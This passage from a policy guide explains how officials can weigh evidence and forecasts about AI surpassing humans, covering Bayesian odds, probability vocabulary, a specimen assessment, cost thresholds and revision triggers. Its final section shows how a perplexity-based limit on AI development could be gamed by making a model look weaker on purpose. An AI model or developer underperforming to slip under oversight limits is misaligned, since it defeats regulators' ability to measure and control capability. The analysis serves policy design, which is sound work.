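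1. Does a law protect its budget, and its director from sudden dismissal?
2. Does it publish on fixed dates that ministers can't change?
3. Does its remit cover general ability and research automation as well as security?
4. Can it test companies' best unreleased models, and does it name the companies that refuse?
5. Does it pay for its own computing, and can it afford thorough tests?
6. Do its staff declare their shares, past employers and job offers, and stay away from tests that involve them?
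7. Does someone else check its standards and repeat some of its tests?
8. Do its staff include people who expect human-level AI soon and people who don't, and does it publish their disagreements?
9. Have its past forecasts been wrong in both directions?

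## Writing the judgement and deciding when to revise it

An official who has followed the steps so far has a test result, a projected trend, an estimate of how fast AI research is speeding up, and conflicting forecasts. She can combine them by asking how much each should change her opinion of the claim.

### Combining unlike evidence

A finding supports a claim to the extent that it would be likelier if the claim were true than if it were false. The arithmetic is easiest in odds, which are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't:

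new odds = old odds × (chance of the finding if the claim is true ÷ chance if it is false)

Suppose she gives the claim about typical workers a 20% chance, or odds of 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25. She thinks AI would have a 60% chance of passing next year's payroll test if the claim were true and a 20% chance if it were false. A pass would be three times as likely if the claim were true, so it would raise the odds to 0.75, or a probability of about 43% (0.75 ÷ 1.75). A failure would be half as likely if the claim were true (40% against 80%), so it would lower her estimate to about 11%.

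The next day a forecaster announces that he now expects human-level AI sooner, because of the payroll result. If the official counts this as a second finding of the same strength, the odds triple again to 2.25 and her estimate rises to 69%, although she has learned nothing new about AI. This mistake is easy to make when forecasters all read the same few charts. A forecaster who had also seen an unreleased model would add some new evidence. If his announcement were 1.2 times as likely with the claim true as with it false, her estimate would rise from 43% to 47%.

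She can avoid counting twice by sorting evidence by where it came from instead of by who cites it.

Sarma and colleagues rate the common signals by how consistent and independent they are. They rate growth in compute, company investment and the general shift towards earlier forecasts highest, and predictions of a specific year lowest. The shift in forecasts probably deserves a lower rating. It appears in surveys, prediction markets and compute-based models, but the people behind all three follow much of the same data, and the review itself warns that forecasting models may agree because they share blind spots.

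Good evidence can also widen a disagreement. If one adviser starts at 5% and another at 50%, the payroll result moves them to 14% and 75%. The gap has grown from 45 percentage points to 61, though neither adviser has made a mistake. A written judgement should therefore give the assessors' starting probabilities as well as their conclusions, so that a minister can see whether they disagree about the new evidence or simply started from different views.

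### Words for probability

Intelligence analysts have had to describe uncertain events to busy ministers for decades, and their employers have fixed what the usual words mean. The table sets the scale in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) beside the one in ODNI's *Analytic Standards*. (ODNI, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, oversees the American intelligence agencies.)

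| UK term | Approximate range | US term | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | Up to 5% | Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% | Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% | Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% | Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% | Likely | 55–80% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% | Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95% or more | Almost certain | 95–99% |

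Lord Leong used the word "could", which is on neither scale. The UK government warns analysts against phrases such as "Y might happen", which suggest a judgement without stating it.

British analysts express probabilities in words because figures can look too precise when little of the evidence is numerical. For AI, it is safer to give both words and figures. A 42% chance is a "realistic possibility" on the British scale but "unlikely" on the American one, and many readers would take "realistic possibility" to mean well below 40%. The British scale also has gaps between its terms, including one at 50%, the chance Daniel Kokotajlo gave for automated research by the end of 2028.

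Both governments distinguish likelihood from confidence, which describes how solid the grounds for a probability are. A tossed coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and no further research will change that, so an analyst can state the figure with high confidence. She might also give a claim about AI a 50% chance of being true, but with low confidence, because a single report from METR could move her estimate to 30% or 70%. The minister needs to know her confidence as well as the probability, because when her confidence is low, it may be worth finding out more before he commits himself.

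The British confidence ratings are high, moderate and low. Analysts choose one by considering how good their information is, how rigorously they have examined it, and how complex and changeable the subject is. Human-level AI is so complex and changeable a subject that few forecasts of it could justify more than a "low" rating on the third criterion.

American analysts are not allowed to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. "We have low confidence that AI is likely to match experts" could mean that the writer puts the chance at around 65% on thin evidence, or doubts it will happen at all. The AI Security Institute's directors created a milder form of this problem when they wrote to Andy Burnham that they "believe, though remain highly uncertain" that AI could outpace human oversight. A reader can't tell whether they thought this 55% likely on good evidence or 80% likely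 on poor evidence.

The American rules also require analysts to state their assumptions and what follows if those assumptions are wrong, consider other explanations, name findings that would change their judgement, and explain any change from their previous judgement. Analysts aren't allowed to avoid a hard judgement for fear of being wrong. British ministers' standard answer on superintelligence, "considerable debate and uncertainty", would break that rule.

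### Two official reports without probabilities

Governments commissioned the nearest thing to a world assessment of AI after their 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. More than 100 experts contributed to its second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and over 30 countries and international bodies, including China and the EU, nominated people to advise on it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) conclude in the report that AI progress by 2030 could plausibly stall, slow, continue or accelerate, and that there is "little expert consensus" on which is most likely. They don't give probabilities for the four paths or recommend policies.

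They handle disagreement by setting out what each side expects and what that expectation depends on. For instance, some experts think shortages of data and energy will hold AI back, while others think AI will speed up its own development. The writing team itself includes people who disagree, such as Tom Davidson, whose simulation produced very fast progress, and Sayash Kapoor, co-author of *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which predicts that AI will change society over decades. A text that both could accept is useful because a minister can trust that neither camp wrote it alone. But it doesn't show how many experts hold each view, so a reader can't tell an even split from a lone dissenter.

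Bengio and colleagues do report other people's probabilities. In a pilot study, AI forecasting experts gave a 20% chance that six years of progress would soon fit into two, while superforecasters gave 8%. Estimates rose to 18% if forecasters assumed that AI beats human researchers at month-long projects. The 18% must be the superforecasters' estimate, since the experts were already at 20%. Unlike a list of scenarios alone, these probabilities show that the two groups disagreed mostly about whether AI would reach that level, and much less about what would follow.

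Their figures were soon out of date. They quoted experts who saw an even chance that AI would score 75% on the undergraduate-level problems in FrontierMath by 2030, and seven months later AI had scored 94% on FrontierMath. They also expected AI to complete software tasks lasting several hours, with 80% success, by 2027. In May 2026, METR found that AI could complete tasks of about three hours at that success rate. The team knew that a yearly schedule was a problem and had already issued an interim update in 2025, which Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* describes.

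The four paths come from a paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, but they aren't an official OECD view. In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) score AI from 1 to 5 on nine abilities, such as language, creativity and handling objects, and describe the scores each path would produce. They add eight variations, including superintelligence and "Forgetful AI", which is very capable but has a poor memory. Separate scores deal well with the jaggedness of AI, because they show which abilities would still be missing.

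Hobbs and colleagues also decline to give probabilities, writing that the evidence is too weak to rule out any of the paths. They interviewed nine experts, including Yoshua Bengio and a staff member at the AI Security Institute. The performance these experts expected by 2030 matched the two middle paths, in which progress slows or continues. Some found superintelligence by 2030 plausible, which could mean a 2% chance or a 50% chance, and others doubted that AI would match people even within decades. The executive summary reports that the experts agreed no path could be dismissed but leaves out which paths they expected, so a busy minister who reads only the summary would miss the most useful finding.

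Hobbs and colleagues had information only up to October 2025. On their slowest path, progress stalls and AI in 2030 is limited to tasks that take people hours, but GPT-6 Astra can already do software tasks that take a week. Other features of that path still fit, such as unreliability and the inability to learn new skills on the job. Hobbs and colleagues didn't specify which result would rule out a stall, so an official has to decide for herself whether it is still worth planning for.

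She should also not count these reports as independent confirmation of each other. Bengio chaired one and gave evidence for the other, and both use the same scenarios. The AI Security Institute provides staff for the international report and helped write the British government's scenarios, which cite that report.

### A specimen assessment

The page below shows how an assessment could go further. Its probabilities, confidence ratings and disagreements between assessors are illustrative, and a real team would have to supply its own. The claims on the page are the three readings defined earlier.

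*Will AI surpass human intelligence by 31 December 2030? Assessment of 5 December 2026.*

| By the deadline, at least one AI system will | Likelihood | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Match typical workers in 15 of 20 desk occupations | Likely (55–75%) | Moderate |
| Beat experts in 18 of those occupations and in ten research fields | Unlikely (25–35%) | Low |
| Clearly beat the best people at virtually all intellectual tasks | Highly unlikely (10–20%) | Low |

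1. *Reasons to expect it.* In a year, the length of software task that AI completes half the time has grown from about five hours to about 40. AI has proved theorems that mathematicians had pursued for decades. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, and attributes most of the increase to AI.
2. *Reasons to doubt it.* In November no model met Epoch AI's standard for its own employees on any task. Models don't learn on the job. Nobody has yet tested them on the 20 occupations.
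3. *Assumptions.* Office work follows software with a delay of no more than three years, and no law, war or financial crisis stops large training runs. If the delay is much longer, the first probability falls below 40%.
4. *Dissent.* One of the eight assessors gives the first claim 30%, because she thinks lasting memory will require a new method. Another gives all three claims at least 50%, because he expects AI to take over AI research in 2027.
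5. *Missing evidence.* Companies hold the scores of their unreleased models and know how much of their research AI does. The government could commission the occupational tests itself, and has not.
6. *Change since last time.* None, as this is the first assessment.
7. *Next review.* 31 March 2027, or within 30 days of any event on the attached list.

The assessors should also file a single number for each claim, such as 65% for the first, because nobody can calculate a Brier score from a range. The range shows roughly how far the team's opinions spread, but it leaves out the dissenters, so they get their own paragraph. If the team instead widened the first range to 30–80% to cover them, it would hide their disagreement and make the judgement harder to prove wrong and much less useful.

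A minister could have used this page to tell the Lords that officials think AI will likely match typical office workers by the end of 2030 but is unlikely to outperform experts by then. Baroness Berger could then have asked what matching office workers would mean for employment, and the House could have checked the forecasts in 2031.

### When the probability matters to a decision

A government doesn't need to settle on one probability before it acts. Preparing for an event is worthwhile if

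probability of the event > cost of preparing ÷ loss that preparing would avert

If preparations cost £1 billion and would avert a loss of £20 billion, they are worth making at any probability above 5%. An adviser who puts the probability at 10% and one who puts it at 50% should both recommend them, so a minister has no reason to wait for the two to agree.

Cass-Beggs and da Mota reason similarly, without the numbers, in *AI National Security Scenarios*, their write-up of a March 2025 workshop that was co-hosted by Canada's Privy Council Office, which advises the prime minister. They accept that people can reasonably doubt whether anyone will build AGI or superintelligence within five years, but think it would be imprudent for governments to be unprepared. Their recommendations range from strengthening cyber defences to preventing anyone from building AGI until a legitimate process has found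 the risk tolerable. Better cyber defences are useful even if AI stops improving, but a worldwide ban would be far more expensive if human-level AI turned out to be safe or distant. The rule therefore requires a much higher probability of disaster, or a much larger loss, to justify a ban.

The rule is easy to abuse. The formula counts only the loss that preparing would prevent, so if the preparations have a 50% chance of working, the threshold in the example doubles to 10%. Anyone who puts the possible loss at £20 trillion can also justify spending £1 billion to prevent it, even if its probability is only one in 20,000. As Sarma and colleagues point out, this kind of argument can support almost any amount of precaution.

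Badly designed rules also have costs that rarely appear in a budget. They can favour big companies over start-ups, discourage people from sharing models openly, and delay AI tools that would help defenders. Nobody can count the inventions such rules prevent. If a licensing scheme costs £1 billion to run and £5 billion in lost innovation, its threshold is 30%, even though the Treasury would see only the £1 billion.

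Present harms also raise the threshold. Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that governments should build resilience against many kinds of harm instead of basing policy on superintelligence. If the £1 billion would otherwise go on preventing fraud that people already commit with AI, and would save the public £3 billion, then preparing for a future AI effectively costs £3 billion. The threshold rises from 5% to 15%, so whether the probability is 10% or 50% now affects the decision.

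| Full cost of a measure that would avert £20 billion | Threshold | What the two advisers should recommend |
|---|---|---|
| £1 billion | 5% | Both should support it |
| £3 billion | 15% | Only the adviser at 50% should support it |
| £6 billion | 30% | Only the adviser at 50% should support it |
| £12 billion | 60% | Both should oppose it |

In the middle two rows, better evidence is worth paying for. If the minister considering the £6 billion measure thinks each adviser equally likely to be right, his own probability is 30%, exactly at the threshold, so he expects to gain nothing by acting now. If a year of testing could show which adviser was right, he would act only if the chance proved to be 50%. That would happen in half of cases, and he would then gain £4 billion on average (0.5 × £20 billion − £6 billion), so knowing the answer is worth about £2 billion to him. Real tests wouldn't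 settle the matter completely, and a year's delay has its own cost, but a team of specialists at £3 million a year still looks cheap.

Some decisions have to be made earlier than they seem to. An employment ministry can wait until it sees workers displaced before paying them, but Sarma and colleagues note that retraining programmes and better unemployment insurance take years of legislation and administration to build. The law and the computer system therefore have to be in place before the payments are needed.

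### What should prompt a revision

Sarma and colleagues say planners should rethink long timelines if, for example, AI completes several-week software projects without help or substantially automates more than half of AI research. Both events are close enough that an official should define them now.

The example doesn't specify a success rate, which can shift the date by nearly two years. At 50% success, AI would reach two-week projects after one more doubling of METR's latest horizon, around March 2027 if the horizon doubles every four months or June 2027 if it doubles every seven. At 80% success, it would take about three and a half doublings, which puts the date in early or late 2028. METR's error ranges can also be wide. In February 2026, the range for Claude Opus 4.6 could support both a claim that AI had reached a week-long horizon and a claim that it had not reached a full working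 day. A trigger should use the lower end of the range or require two independent measurements.

Judging whether the second event has happened depends on what companies disclose and what they count. It has already happened at Anthropic if measured by share of code written, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it has happened by share of research hours. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had given an unusually detailed account of how far it had automated its research, and had admitted in the same post that it didn't yet know how to reach full automation safely. OpenAI's forecasts have become harder to check. In October 2025 it aimed to have an AI that could do research on its own by March 2028. The Decoder reports that Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki have since written that AI "may" by then be doing "a significant fraction" of the company's research alongside its staff.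 A significant fraction could be 20% or 70%, so the forecast could come true without meeting the trigger.

A list of triggers should include disappointments as well. Otherwise every review will start with good news for the people who expect AGI soon. The list attached to the specimen might look like this:

| Event | Claims to review | Likely direction |
|---|---|---|
| AI completes two-week software projects with 80% success, by the lower end of the error range | All three | Up |
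| Outside assessors confirm that AI has taken over more than half of research hours at a leading company | Experts and superintelligence | Up |
| Payroll managers prefer the AI's work in more than 60 of 100 new assignments | Typical workers | Up |
| The best 50% time horizon fails to double in 12 months on tasks long enough to measure it | All three | Down |
| Scores on Epoch AI's office tasks stay flat for a year while benchmark scores rise | Typical workers and experts | Down |
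| Two leading companies cut their spending on compute | All three | Down |

Sarma and colleagues suggest triggers for reassessment, but they warn against "trip wires" that would change policy automatically. AI has already passed professional exams and mastered tests that were expected to challenge it for years, and policy changed little after each one. Experts disagree about what such results mean, and nobody can foresee the circumstances in which they will arrive. Sarma and colleagues' own list of indicators supports the warning. Early in 2026 it described AI as well below expert level on FrontierMath, but by the autumn models had nearly full marks. An automatic rule tied to that benchmark would have changed policy because of progress in mathematics, regardless of what had happened in medicine or law.

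Triggers with no consequences are easy to explain away, because an official can find a reason why the latest result doesn't count. A reasonable compromise is for each trigger to require a review but not a particular policy. Within 30 days of a trigger, the assessors would publish new probabilities or explain why they had kept the old ones, and the minister would have to reply.

The assessors should also check that they aren't postponing a revision they already expect. If they are fairly sure that the next review will raise their estimate, they should raise it today. Before the payroll test, the official in the earlier example thought AI had a 28% chance of passing. A pass would raise her estimate to 43% and a failure would lower it to 11%, so the estimate she expected to hold after the test was the 20% she started with (0.28 × 43 + 0.72 × 11 ≈ 20).

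### OpenAI's proposal to limit AI by perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed using a threshold to limit AI development, a stronger measure than a review. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026) reports that Pachocki called for limits across the industry, which could depend partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A week later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Laboratories would have to show that their safeguards worked before passing each limit. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) explains that the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved.

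Perplexity has advantages for this purpose. It is a single number that changes gradually, and testers can calculate it with little compute, even for a model that the company never intends to release. Unlike a benchmark, it doesn't run out of hard questions. OpenAI's recent gains seem to have come largely from pre-training, so a limit on perplexity would probably constrain OpenAI early. This is some evidence that the offer is sincere.

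On 4 December Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game, and that limiting it would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning. OpenAI's o3 supports the first point, because it was much more capable than GPT-4o at almost the same loss, so a limit on perplexity would not have prevented any of that improvement.

The limit would be easy to game. A lower perplexity means a stronger model, so a company near the limit would want its model to look worse. It could leave text like the test sample out of the training data, or train the model to predict that kind of text slightly badly, and lose little ability elsewhere. It could also stop pre-training just short of the limit and put the rest of its compute into reinforcement learning. Kaplan works for a competitor, but anyone can check these arguments without trusting him.

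Perplexity also doesn't show how an AI compares with people. Even early language models that could barely write a coherent page were better than people at guessing the next piece of text. To limit superintelligence "relative to people", assessors would still need tests in which people and AI do the same work.

Perplexity is more promising as a trigger for a review. An independent body could keep a secret sample of text and code and measure every leading company's models on it each quarter, so that companies were no longer measured on different samples. If perplexity fell much faster than forecast, the assessors would have good reason to reconsider their dates. If it stayed level, they would learn very little, because a company might have improved its models in another way or made them look weaker on purpose.
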